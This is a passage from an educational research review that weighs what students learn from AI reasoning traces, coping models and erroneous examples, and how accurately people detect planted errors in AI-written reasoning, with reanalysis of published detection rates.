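Schunk and colleagues think the coping models worked partly because the children saw the models as similar to themselves. In both experiments, children rated their own ability as closer to that of a coping model. But the coping models also demonstrated how to deal with difficulty, and the experiments couldn't separate the two explanations. In a 1985 study by Schunk and Hanson, however, children learned subtraction equally well from coping and mastery models, possibly because they had already had some success with easier subtraction. Schunk and colleagues warn that for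 ordinary learners, a struggling model might backfire by making the task look hard.

Ordinary learners can also gain a lot from a flawless model. Fidalgo, Torrance and colleagues (2015) gave 62 sixth-grade students a four-part writing course. Almost all the improvement came from the part in which students observed a mastery model and discussed what they saw.

### What a student could copy from a trace

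Suppose an AI first accepts the web page's claim that the two price changes cancel, and writes down 100 as the price before tax. It then tests the claim on a price of 100, which rises to 120 and then falls to 96, so it drops the claim and corrects its answer.

This worked solution resembles a coping model. Besides the right answer, it gives the student a method they could copy, which is to pick an easy number, carry out the steps in the claim and compare the result with what the claim promises. The method requires no algebra and works on other claims. For example, if a shop advertises 50% off and then another 50% off, a student might wonder whether the item is free. A price of 100 falls to 50 and then to 25, so the item is not free.

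One trace may not show students the limits of testing a claim with a number. A single number can disprove a general claim but can't prove one. A student who tests "doubling a number is the same as squaring it" with 2 will get 4 both times and may believe the claim. A better trace would try a second number or explain why the result holds.

Other correct traces would give students less to copy. One might go straight to the formula 1 − p², which is shorter and more general but of little use to a student who doesn't know algebra. In another, the AI might write "wait, that's wrong" and replace 100 with 96. The student would see that the AI had changed its mind, but not how it found the mistake. A summary could also remove the method from a good trace by keeping the conclusion that the changes don't cancel and leaving out the test with 100, 120 and 96.

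The comparison with coping models also has a weak point, because a teacher prompted the corrections in the fraction videos. The children didn't see anyone become suspicious and check a claim unprompted, which is what a student would need to learn from the AI. The other possible explanation, that children identified with the models, probably applies even less well to an AI. A student who thinks the AI is far more capable than they are may see its mistake as a sign that the problem is hard, or may not compare themselves with it at all.

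### How far a trace resembles a worked example

A worked example leaves out most of what happens when somebody solves a problem. Hoogerheide and Roelle explain that it usually shows a procedure in the form novices should learn, which can differ from how an expert would carry it out. A reasoning trace is closer to the actual process of solving a problem, since nobody edits it for a learner.

Some teaching materials show more of the process. According to *Example-based learning*, a study of physiotherapy teaching, process-oriented worked examples also give the principles and strategies that experts use. *Example-based learning in heuristic domains* describes examples that include tentative and exploratory steps, for subjects such as essay writing and argumentation that have no single correct procedure. These examples are probably the most similar to a trace, but their writers know how they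 end and can choose detours that teach something.

Detours in a model's reasoning may teach students nothing. In the price problem, a model might check whether the tax should come before the fall in price, even though 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 × 1.1 is 105.60 in any order. An expert can skip this check, but a beginner doesn't know that it is safe to skip and has to keep track of which earlier lines still hold after each detour. Cognitive load theory predicts that this would use up some of the working memory that a worked example is supposed to free.

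The uncertainty about whether the trace is correct matters more. A student with a textbook can usually assume that a puzzling line is right and concentrate on why. With an AI, the line could be puzzling because the student has misunderstood or because the model has made a mistake. Checking every line leaves the student less attention for learning the structure of the problem. A student who doesn't check learns as efficiently as from a worked example, but can learn the model's mistakes just as easily.

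An unsound worked solution does the most harm to beginners. Research on prior knowledge suggests that they gain more from studying a solution than advanced students do, but they are also less able to check whether its steps are sound.

These experiments also don't show whether worked solutions affect students' habit of checking. Most of the studies in the mathematics meta-analysis measured the accuracy of students' answers. Adler mentions a few in which worked examples reduced students' overconfidence. That is a little closer to the question, but a student could become better at judging their own knowledge and still trust every web page. The coping models raised students' confidence, which could make a student more willing to question a source or less inclined to think that checking is necessary. Schunk and colleagues measured how well children could add and subtract fractions and how confident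 they felt, but didn't test whether the children would object to someone else's wrong answer shown without warning.

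## What students learn from an error that is pointed out

Teachers can also give students erroneous examples, which are worked solutions with a deliberate mistake. Students are warned about the mistake and have to find, explain or correct it. An AI that flags a false claim and explains why it is false does something similar, so experiments with erroneous examples are the closest evidence on what students can learn from a flag. On average, these examples work slightly better than other good ways to study, and the benefit depends heavily on whether anyone explains the mistake.

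### From finding a mistake to avoiding it

Suppose a worksheet shows the work of Sam, an invented student. Sam repeats the error from the web page in the price problem, assuming that the two changes cancel, and gets 110 after tax. Students read that Sam has made a mistake, and have to find it, explain why it is wrong and write what Sam should have written. According to *Learning from errors?*, a study of how medical students learn statistics, an erroneous example contains a common misconception, a few prompts or hints, and the correct solution.

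The student first has to locate the mistake. Someone who knows only that 110 is wrong may blame the tax, and someone who shares the belief that the two changes cancel won't see a mistake. Next, the student has to explain that the second 20% applies to 120, not 100. Saying only that "Sam got the wrong price" won't help with the next problem. Finally, the student corrects the solution, but can do this without understanding the mistake if the right answer is printed nearby.

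Finally, the student has to remember that equal percentage changes don't cancel. The student might later remember Sam's claim that they do, but forget that it was a mistake. In *Refuting Misconceptions*, Di Lonardo Burr, Douglas and colleagues (2020) note that some educators similarly worry that students who are shown errors might start making them.

Knowing what doesn't work is called negative knowledge. Barbieri and Silla (2023), in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures*, connect it to Robert Siegler's theory that people know several strategies for a problem and that these compete each time the problem comes up. A student who has seen only correct solutions may know how to calculate successive percentages but still assume, when in a hurry, that an increase and a decrease of the same percentage cancel out. Learning why this fails should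 make the student less tempted to do it and more confident in the correct strategy.

Theories of learning differ on whether the extra work of studying an error helps students. *The influence of the order and congruency* describes cascade theory, in which people learn when they get stuck, reflect and repair what they know. A wrong step is more likely than a right one to make a student stop. Cognitive load theory suggests that studying an error could overload a beginner, who has to keep the correct steps in mind while looking for the wrong one and working out what is wrong with it.

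### Students who can't find the error

In a 2007 experiment that Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues describe, Große and Renkl tested how much students need to know to learn from errors. University students explained correct and erroneous solutions to probability problems on paper. Those who knew more about probability learned more from the erroneous examples. Those who knew less learned from them only when the material highlighted the errors. With the highlighting, students didn't have to find the errors themselves, but they still had to explain what was wrong.

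Heemsoth and Heinze (2014) taught sixth-grade students to multiply and divide fractions over 11 lessons, with either correct or erroneous examples. The students who saw errors came to understand incorrect strategies better, but only those who started with good knowledge of fractions also became better at fractions. Evidently, a student can learn that a method is wrong without learning what to do instead. Weaker students gained more from correct examples.

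Extra help seems to make errors more useful to weaker students. In a 2011 study by Stark and colleagues, medical students with little prior knowledge benefited from both correct and erroneous cases when the cases came with detailed feedback. The decimal tutor described below prompted students at each stage and showed them whether their responses were right, and it helped students with both low and high prior knowledge. These studies differ in subject, age and format, so they don't prove that the help made the difference. But that explanation is plausible, because a student who can't find or explain an error needs someone else to do it.

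### Gains that appear a week later

Children often treat decimals like whole numbers, for example by thinking that 0.25 is larger than 0.7 because 25 is larger than 7. In *Using erroneous examples to improve mathematics learning with a web-based tutoring system*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues (2014) taught decimals to 208 middle-school students. One group identified, explained and corrected a fictional student's errors. The other solved comparable problems and received feedback. The groups scored about the same on a test immediately afterwards, but a week later the students who had studied errors scored 0.62 standard deviations higher.

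*Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (McLaren, Adams and Mayer, 2015) repeated the experiment with 390 students. Again the groups did not differ at first, but a week later the students who had studied erroneous examples were ahead, this time by 0.33 standard deviations. The students who solved problems also had to explain their solutions, so explaining alone can't account for the advantage.

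Neither experiment had a group that studied correct examples, so some of the benefit may have come from reading worked solutions rather than from the errors in them.

In *Erroneous examples as desirable difficulty*, Adams, McLaren and colleagues suggest an explanation for the delay. "Desirable difficulties" are ways of studying that are harder at the time but make learning last longer. In both decimal experiments, though, the students who only solved problems liked the lessons more, and in the larger one they also found the software easier to use. A company that judged an AI tutor by student ratings, or by how well students did on the next question, could easily conclude that pointing out errors didn't help.

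*Learning from errors?* repeats a common view that errors help students learn partly because confusion forces them to think more deeply. Richey, Andres-Bray and colleagues (2019), in *More confusion and frustration, better learning*, tested this with records of students' work in the decimal tutor. They built software that used each student's actions to infer "confrustion", their word for a mixture of confusion and frustration.

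Students who worked on erroneous examples showed more confrustion (confusion and frustration), as expected. But in both groups, students with more confrustion scored lower on the immediate and delayed tests, although the relationship was weaker among those who studied errors. Richey and colleagues conclude that students who studied errors learned more despite their confrustion, not because of it. The link with lower scores is a correlation, and students who find decimals hard would probably be both more confused and less successful. Still, the finding gives no reason to make AI reasoning confusing on purpose.

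### Studies that found no benefit

In *The Effectiveness Of Comparing Correct and Incorrect Examples for Learning About Decimal Magnitude*, Durkin (2009; published with Rittle-Johnson in 2012) randomly assigned 74 fourth and fifth graders to compare either two correct examples or a correct example with an incorrect one. Students who saw incorrect examples learned correct procedures better and remembered more of the key concepts. Their explanations also mentioned correct concepts, such as how large a decimal is, more often, so the errors had not distracted them from the right ideas.

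A larger study, Durkin's *The Effectiveness of Incorrect Examples and Comparison When Learning About Decimal Magnitude* (2012), did not find the same benefit from placing an error beside its correction. The 342 students worked with a partner for about two hours and answered prompts to explain what they saw. Some compared correct and incorrect examples, some studied them one after the other, and some saw only correct examples. Overall, the three groups did about equally well on concepts and procedures, and made misconception errors about equally often.

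Students who had made few misconception errors beforehand learned procedures better when they saw the correct and incorrect examples separately than when they compared them. About 36% of all the students were still highly confident when they made errors after the lessons. Durkin recommends testing erroneous examples again with more guidance, which suggests that a prompt alone may not be enough.

Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues also found no clear benefit from adding wrong answers to a fraction tutor for adults. Their analysis covered 75 Canadian undergraduates, who had 20 minutes to solve six word problems with hints and feedback. For 39 of them, each problem began with a fictional character's wrong answer. They chose the character's error from three options, solved the problem themselves and then advised the character on how to avoid the mistake. The other 36 solved the same problems without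 seeing the errors. Both groups improved, and their gains did not differ significantly.

Seeing errors may have helped students with less prior knowledge more, the opposite of the pattern in Große and Renkl's experiment. Among students with low initial scores, those who saw errors gained 5.6 points on an 18-point test, compared with 3.5 for those who only solved problems. Among students with high initial scores, the gains were 1.0 and 2.0 points, respectively. With only 15 to 19 students in each of the four groups, this pattern could be due to chance (p = .058). If it is real, one reason may be that the tutor supplied a short list of possible errors, so weaker students didn't have to find the mistake unaided.

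Erroneous examples should mainly reduce misconceptions, so the types of error students made could be more informative than their total scores. Conceptual errors fell from 107 to 47 in one group and from 109 to 72 in the other, but the paper's text and table contradict each other about which group was which.

This null result is weaker evidence against erroneous examples than the title of a conference paper about the tutor may suggest. Burr, Vorobeva and colleagues called the paper *Supplementing problem solving with erroneous examples does not improve learning*, but in the journal article's statistical analysis, the results were only about 2.8 times as likely if erroneous examples made no difference as if they did. The students also took the final test immediately after using the tutor, and the decimal experiments would have shown no benefit either if they had ended at that point.

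### A small average effect

*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 effect sizes from 42 papers. The experiments compared erroneous examples with correct examples or with problem solving. The average effect was g = 0.136, which would move a student from the middle of the comparison group to above about 55% of it.

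The effect of 0.136 for erroneous examples is much smaller than the 0.48 that Barbieri and colleagues found for worked examples in mathematics, but the comparison groups differed. The worked-example studies often compared students who studied examples with students who solved problems alone. In some of the erroneous-example studies, the comparison group studied correct solutions, which already works well, so 0.136 partly reflects how much errors add to that method.

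An effect this small would also explain much of the disagreement between experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard test, researchers would need about 850 students in each of two groups. The fraction tutor study had fewer than 40 in each group, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.65 or more. Even Durkin's study, with 342 students in three groups, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.37 or more. Most studies of this size will miss a small benefit, and those that find one will tend to overestimate it.

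Alemdag and colleagues also found that students learned more from erroneous examples when the lesson explained the error, or prompted students to explain it, than when it did neither. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a summary for teachers from the University of Maine at Presque Isle (UMPI), describes a systematic review by Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer (2025) of 40 studies from mathematics, medicine and science. They found that errors can help students learn both what to do and what not to do, but that the benefits depend on the prompts and feedback, the difficulty of the task and what the student already knows. UMPI suggests introducing more error analysis as students gain expertise, so that beginners aren't overwhelmed.

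### Why explanations might matter more for errors

Part of the explanation may be that a student who copies a correct solution without thinking hard about it still has a method that works. To get something useful from Sam's solution, the student has to learn why it is wrong, either from someone else or by working it out. Otherwise, the student has seen only a method that doesn't work.

A mistake also gives the student something more specific to explain. A student asked why it is right to take 20% of 120 might reply "because the price is now 120", which is correct but could just repeat the line above. To explain why Sam's answer is wrong, the student has to say what Sam assumed and where that assumption fails. Good prompts can make this explanation harder to avoid. *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (2026) recommends asking students to identify the first invalid step, justify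 why it fails and propose a correction. In Sam's case, this would point students to the claim that the changes cancel rather than to the final 110.

An experiment with algebra students supports this account. Barbieri and Silla analysed the work of students from 11 classes at a middle school in the US Midwest. The data came from an experiment with 206 students that Barbieri and Booth published in 2020. The students were randomly assigned to one of four kinds of lesson. One group explained errors in incorrect solutions, and another explained why correct solutions worked. A third group saw correct solutions but answered questions about a mistake someone might make. The fourth group solved the same problems without examples.

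On a test of algebra concepts, students who had studied any of the three kinds of example scored higher than students who had only solved problems. The students who studied examples also made fewer of the targeted errors during the lessons, which statistically accounted for their higher scores. On an equation-solving test, only the students who had studied displayed errors did better than those who had only solved problems. When they explained the examples, they more often gave the principles behind a procedure, which seemed to account for their advantage.

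This result suggests that a displayed error could help by getting students to think about why a procedure works. It doesn't prove that errors are better than correct examples for learning to solve equations. Only the students who studied errors scored significantly higher than the problem solvers, but they did not score significantly higher than the students who studied correct examples. The researchers also didn't assign anyone to write good explanations, so abler students may have both explained more and learned more.

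The contrast with correct examples may also come partly from the method. Like Barbieri and colleagues, Alemdag and colleagues compared different studies, which may have differed in more than their explanations. The finding by Alemdag and colleagues also covers both explanations that the lesson supplied and explanations that students produced, so it can't show that students must do the explaining themselves.

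Self-explanation prompts can also hinder learning from errors. A 2018 paper by Heitzmann, Fischer and Fischer reports that they did so for teachers learning diagnostic skills from worked examples with errors. Alemdag and colleagues' average is strong evidence for including some explanation of an error, but weaker evidence for any particular way of providing it.

### What different flags should teach

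No experiment described so far used AI reasoning, but the findings lead to some predictions about it. They depend on how much of the work the AI does and how much it leaves to the student:

| What the student sees | Who finds the error | Who explains it | Who corrects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An erroneous example with prompts | The student | The student | The student |
| A flag with a reason and the right answer | The AI | The AI | The AI |
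| A bare flag with the right answer | The AI | Nobody | The AI |
| A miss that nobody marks | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

When the AI flags the web page's claim and explains why it is wrong, its reasoning resembles an erroneous example with a supplied explanation, one of the conditions that Alemdag and colleagues found helpful. A student who reads it should be less likely to cancel percentages in a later problem. Showing where the error is should help beginners in particular, as highlighting did in the probability experiment.

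Students will probably benefit less than in the best experiments, because they can skip the flag entirely. The fraction tutor didn't let students move on until they had answered every item correctly, whereas a chatbot usually gives the answer even if the student doesn't read the flag. Even students who read carefully do less work than they would with an erroneous example, since the AI has already found, explained and corrected the mistake.

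In *Deliberate Erring Improves Far Transfer of Learning More Than Errorless Elaboration* (Wong, 2023), undergraduates studied science texts by writing statements they knew to be wrong and then correcting them. They applied what they learned to distant subjects better than when they wrote correct statements and also found and corrected other students' errors. Each of the three experiments had only 40 participants, and they used science texts rather than worked solutions. But if students learn less from finding and correcting someone else's error than from making and correcting their own, they may learn even less from reading an AI's correction.

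A bare flag, such as "that claim is incorrect; the price before tax is 96", gives the student the right answer and a reason to distrust the web page, but not the explanation that seems to make errors useful. A student who already understands percentages can supply the reason, much as the stronger students in the probability experiment could learn from errors that were not highlighted. A beginner may learn only that this claim is false, and still think that 50% off followed by another 50% off makes an item free.

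An AI could also warn about a mistake that nobody has made, for example by solving the problem correctly and adding that people often cancel the two changes. This resembles the algebra lessons in which students saw correct solutions and answered questions about potential errors. Those lessons helped students with concepts about as much as lessons that displayed errors. They did not significantly improve students' equation solving, so a warning may teach procedures less effectively than an error the student can see.

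What students learn also depends on whose mistake is flagged. If the student believed that the changes cancel, the flag corrects the student's own error. Alemdag and colleagues treat learning from one's own errors as a separate, much more researched subject, so their average shouldn't be applied directly here. If the claim came from a web page and the student never believed it, there may be no misconception to remove. *Analysing The Impact of Erroneous Examples on Third-Grade Students' Problem-Solving Proficiency* (García Olivares, del Olmo-Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) cites Janet Metcalfe's warning that other people's errors could even impair learning in someone who would not have made them.

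An unmarked miss does not count as an erroneous example because it contains the misconception but no prompt, hint or correct solution. The student has no reason to look for a mistake and is likely to read the text as an ordinary worked solution. So the benefits of erroneous examples are not evidence that AI errors help students by giving them something to correct.

### Errors that students expect

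In almost all these experiments, students knew that they were looking at a mistake because the worksheet or tutor told them so or asked them to correct it. The experiments therefore don't test whether students would suspect an error on their own, as they would first have to do when using an AI.

García Olivares and colleagues ran a study under more ordinary conditions. In Spain, 85 third-grade students studied word problems once a week for six weeks. Two classes received a mix of correct and erroneous examples and were told that any example might contain an error. Two other classes received only correct examples and knew that they were all correct. The classes that had to look for errors did better on the final test, after accounting for initial scores.

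These children had to judge each example, but they were still "checking on cue", in Kubsch's phrase, because they had been instructed to expect mistakes. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, so differences between the classes may have affected the result. In the final test, the children solved word problems, which can't show whether they would notice an error in a solution they had no reason to doubt.

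A few of the other studies measured something closer to checking. In the first decimal experiment, students who had studied errors were also 0.49 standard deviations better at judging whether their own test answers were correct. Barbieri, Booth and colleagues (2021) gave 75 algebra students a textbook unit with either ordinary practice problems or a mixture that included correct, incorrect and incomplete examples. The students with the examples became better at anticipating errors someone might make.

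Both skills would help a student check an AI's work. A student who knows that people often cancel percentages is more likely to pause when an AI does it. But judging your own answer is different from doubting someone else's, and a student who can list common errors when asked may not look for them unprompted. The errors in these lessons were mostly well-known misconceptions, and a model can make mistakes that no teacher would have thought to include.

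It also matters who is supposed to have made the mistake. Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, following Adams and colleagues, recommend attributing the error to a hypothetical student so that no real student is embarrassed. This is sensible teaching, but it means that the learner never has to question an authority. Disagreeing with a hypothetical student takes less courage than disagreeing with a web page that looks official or an AI that has been right all week. To find out whether practice with marked errors helps students question such sources, researchers would need a hidden test like the one Kubsch proposes.

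## How well readers find errors in AI reasoning

A student can learn from a mistake in an AI's reasoning only by noticing it or hearing about it from someone else. Researchers have tested how often people notice such mistakes, usually by showing them reasoning with a planted error and asking whether anything is wrong. Asking people this prompts them to check, so these experiments probably overestimate how many errors a student would catch during homework. Even so, readers miss many errors, especially when the reasoning leaves something out.

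### Missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 crowd workers in the United States one chain of AI reasoning each. In each chain, the AI discussed a photograph and a short description of an everyday situation, then judged whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some chains were sound. In the others, the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. The workers said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the AI's verdict and how much they would trust the system.

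Workers reported an error in 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Treating a chain as accepted when the worker reported no error gives a d' of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.7 for missing steps.

Readers can catch a contradiction by comparing two statements, and an invented detail by comparing it with the photograph, but a missing step leaves no text to check. Park and colleagues suggest that readers may also fill the gap themselves, assuming that the step was too obvious to write down. That assumption is often sensible, since every explanation leaves something out. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including wrong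 ones, but that inconsistencies in the explanations could reduce reliance on wrong answers.

AI models had the same trouble with missing steps when Park and colleagues asked them to check the chains. Detection rose from 31% with a general question about errors to 79% with a list of possible types, while false alarms stayed at 20%. A question specifically about missing steps raised detection to 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%. Missing steps were also the most common error in reasoning that six models wrote about similar scenarios, so readers may be worst at noticing the most common type of error.

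Reasoning that fails to question a source most resembles the chains with a missing step, because it never tests the source's claim. This comparison is an inference, since Park and colleagues did not test reasoning built on a false source. In the price problem, the reasoning that leads to 110 doesn't contradict itself, and the false claim doesn't look invented because it matches the web page the student has just read.

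The comparison is imperfect because the false claim is written on the page, and a student who understands successive percentages can reject it immediately. A student who doesn't may find the error even harder to notice than a gap in a moral argument, since most adults can follow a moral argument without special knowledge.

### Agreement with the verdict

Park and colleagues also varied the verdict. In some chains it matched the majority view of the situation, and in others they reversed it. This changed how often the workers reported errors:

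| Chain of reasoning | Error reported when the verdict matched the majority view | Error reported when it went against the majority view |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Workers missed more errors when the verdict was popular, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. They seem to have distinguished sound chains from flawed ones at least as well when they were likely to agree with the verdict. For missing steps, d' is about 1.3 with the popular verdict and 0.6 with the unpopular one, and it is also higher with the popular verdict for the other two errors. The popular verdict shifted the workers' criterion, making them less ready to report any error, so the extra misses may not mean that people stop looking once they like the conclusion. The exact d' values are uncertain because each group had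 roughly 100 people, so the 4% represents about four people.

It can be reasonable to suspect the reasoning behind an unpopular verdict, because a conclusion that seems wrong may rest on a faulty step. This is a good method in mathematics, so a student who can see that 110 is too high should reread the reasoning. A student who believes that the changes cancel expects 110 and doesn't have that reason to reread it. In the closest case in the experiment, where a step was missing but the verdict was popular, 69% of people reported nothing.

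People who missed an error rated the reasoning almost as highly as sound reasoning was rated. On seven-point scales, they averaged 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, compared with 4.21 and 3.23 for sound reasoning. People who reported the error averaged 3.30 and 1.99. These are correlations. Noticing an error may reduce trust, but distrustful people may also look harder for errors.

### Confident wording

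Park and colleagues had GPT-4 add hedges such as "might" and "perhaps" to some reasoning chains and confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others, without changing the content. Workers reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system barely changed.

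Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes readers detect fewer errors. Part of the drop could instead have occurred because workers needed more evidence before reporting an error. The three rates for tone average about 46%, whereas workers reported errors in about 58% of flawed chains overall, so the rates for tone probably include sound chains. Some of the errors that workers stopped reporting may therefore have been false alarms. But the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that confident wording also made workers miss some real errors.

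The workers found fewer errors in confident reasoning than in neutral reasoning, though they trusted both about equally. A student therefore can't avoid missing errors by watching for a change in their own trust.

### Mistakes on problems the reader can't solve

Most adults can form an opinion about an everyday moral situation, but a student with a hard physics problem may have no opinion about the answer. The mistakes the student sees also come from the AI itself, not from a researcher. Palod and colleagues created a similar situation by recruiting high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow the AI's explanations but usually not enough to solve the exam problems. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers, half of them wrong.

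Besides the groups that saw a trace, a summary or an independent justification, one group saw the answer alone and another saw arguments for and against it. Palod and colleagues compared the five groups of 25 people on a measure they call false trust:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Because half of the answers were wrong, the share of accepted answers that were wrong equals F/(H + F), where H and F are the shares of correct and wrong answers that people accepted. For the answer alone, it is 54.2/(60.4 + 54.2), or 47.3%. The last two columns below show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the published rates.

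| What people saw | Correct answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | False trust | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Independent justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

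For the answer alone, z is about 0.26 for H and 0.11 for F. The difference gives a d' of about 0.2, which is barely better than guessing. For the full trace, the values are 0.67 and 0.10, so d' is about 0.6 and c is about −0.4. (Elsewhere in the paper the rates differ by about a percentage point, for example 61% and 53% for the answer alone, but this hardly changes the results.)

Palod and colleagues describe traces and justifications as "persuasive but not informative", and say that they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are correct. The pooled figures suggest that the trace both informed people and made them more accepting. People who saw it accepted about 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw the answer alone, but almost the same share of the wrong ones. They accepted 75% of the correct answers and 54% of the wrong ones. If the trace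 had only made them more accepting, with d' (their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones) unchanged and c (their bias toward accepting or rejecting) at −0.4, they would have accepted about 68% and 62%.

The justification fits the description a little better, because people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than any other group. But their d' was also higher than that of people who saw only the answer.

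These differences could easily be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of correct answers and 100 of wrong ones. If all the judgements were independent, the 95% range for the trace's gain in d' would be about −0.1 to 0.9. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everyone. The shift in c is about as uncertain. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether traces inform readers or merely persuade them.

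None of these texts helped much. Even the best groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. People who had the full trace and would earn money for judging correctly still missed more than half of the wrong answers.

People judged answers less accurately when they said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they said the trace hadn't helped. An unhelpful trace may be a weak sign that the answer is wrong, because the published rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful ones. However, people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong.

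The trace seemed to help people who didn't already know the solution. Those who thought they might solve the problem with more time judged 61.7% of answers correctly with the trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. For those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 58.9% and 46.7%. People who said they knew the solution immediately did better with the answer alone (80.0%) than with the trace (63.6%). These subgroups are smaller still, but the pattern makes sense if someone who knows the solution gains little from the AI's reasoning and could abandon a correct judgement because of it.

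### Arguments for and against

Palod and colleagues favour showing people arguments on both sides. The group that saw these arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers of the five groups and had the lowest false trust. Compared with people who saw only the answer, they accepted about 7 percentage points more of the correct answers and 7 points fewer of the wrong ones. Their d' (ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones) therefore rose, while their criterion (overall tendency to accept or reject answers) hardly changed.

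Palod and colleagues say that showing people both arguments was the only condition that really improved their ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The calculation doesn't support that, because d' was about the same for people who saw the trace, and so was accuracy, at 60.4%. The two groups differed more in the kind of mistakes they made. People who saw both arguments rejected more correct answers, while people who saw the trace accepted more incorrect ones.

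Whether the trace or both arguments work better depends on how reliable the AI is. If 95% of its answers were correct and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates as before, readers of the trace would judge about 74% of answers correctly and readers of both arguments about 67%. A student might still prefer the arguments if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rechecking a correct one. At 95% reliability, false trust for the trace would also be about 4% instead of 41.9%, even though readers would be no better at judging answers.

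When readers are given an argument against every answer, right or wrong, they have to work out whether the possible mistake is a real one. In one of the problems, R1 gave the correct value of an integral, π²/4 − 2. The argument against it was that a sign error at one step would have led to π²/4 + 2, which is true, but R1 had not made that error. A flag is different because an AI that flags a false claim has, at least in principle, found something specific to object to.

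*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study of fact-checking, also found that two-sided arguments can lower accuracy. Seeing ChatGPT's supporting and refuting arguments side by side made people more accurate when its ordinary, one-sided explanation was wrong, but less accurate when that explanation was right. Overall, people did not do significantly better with both arguments than with passages from relevant sources. Their most common strategy was to pick the more convincing argument, which works only if that argument is also the true one.

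### Students as readers

A few experiments have recruited university students to check AI solutions. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports on the work of 125 undergraduates at two American universities. Each student checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems, and nine of the solutions contained a planted error. Students who read ordinary step-by-step text judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly and identified the faulty step in 66.1% of the flawed ones. They had no time limit and took about 65 seconds per solution. Students who used interactive displays did better.

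All these students had taken mathematics beyond high school, so they should have been able to solve the problems themselves. Yet those who read plain text misjudged about a quarter of the solutions, although their only task was to check them. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%. With only one sound solution per person, the experiment can't show how well students would distinguish sound work from flawed work in a more realistic mix. The students may also have doubted themselves after finding several errors in a row, since most people don't expect so many solutions to be wrong.

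Readers did much better in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026). Fifty people recruited in university classes read GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they identified the faulty step in 95.5% of flawed solutions and reported an error in only 7.7% of sound ones. With a format that broke the problem into smaller questions, they found errors almost as often but also reported errors in 20.8% of sound solutions. Even so, more of them named this format than the step-by-step one as the best for locating errors.

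These solutions average about four steps, so they are easier to check than most traces. Each person also read six versions of a solution to the same problem, some with an error and some without. Someone who has just read a sound version can spot the error in the next one by comparing them, which a student with a single answer can't do. The counts are also small, and the false-alarm rates probably represent 2 of 26 solutions and 5 of 24. The 66.1% from Zhou and colleagues is probably a better guide to how often students locate an error in one plain solution to an easy problem.

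A student who finds a false step in a model's reasoning can't tell from that alone whether it affected the answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked people which steps in a model's reasoning had influenced later ones. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Students can still check whether a step is true, but reading the reasoning gives them little idea of which steps the model used.

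Students may also reject a correct solution because they don't understand it. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, gave 20 trainee physics teachers in Uruguay a problem about the electric field of a charged rod. The trainees first wrote down what they would look for in a classmate's solution, then attempted the problem in groups, and then asked ChatGPT or Gemini to solve it. All 20 AI solutions were correct. After one reading, 16 trainees leaned towards accepting the solution but wanted to check something, and the other four did not accept it.

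This apparent vigilance had different causes. Trainees who had solved at least part of the problem checked signs, units and whether the method suited the question. The 12 who hadn't reached a consistent result mostly couldn't follow the integrals. One of them wanted more detail "because there are steps it skips that seem important to me". Unlike most of the crowd workers in Park and colleagues' experiment, that trainee noticed missing steps, but the gaps made the solution hard to follow, whereas the false claim in the price problem makes that solution easier to follow.

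The trainees' caution doesn't show whether they would have caught an error, because there were none. The activity had also prepared them to be critical by asking for their criteria at the start. Suárez and González suggest that trainees might accept an answer more readily on a simpler problem, where the steps are easier to follow.

### Experts as readers

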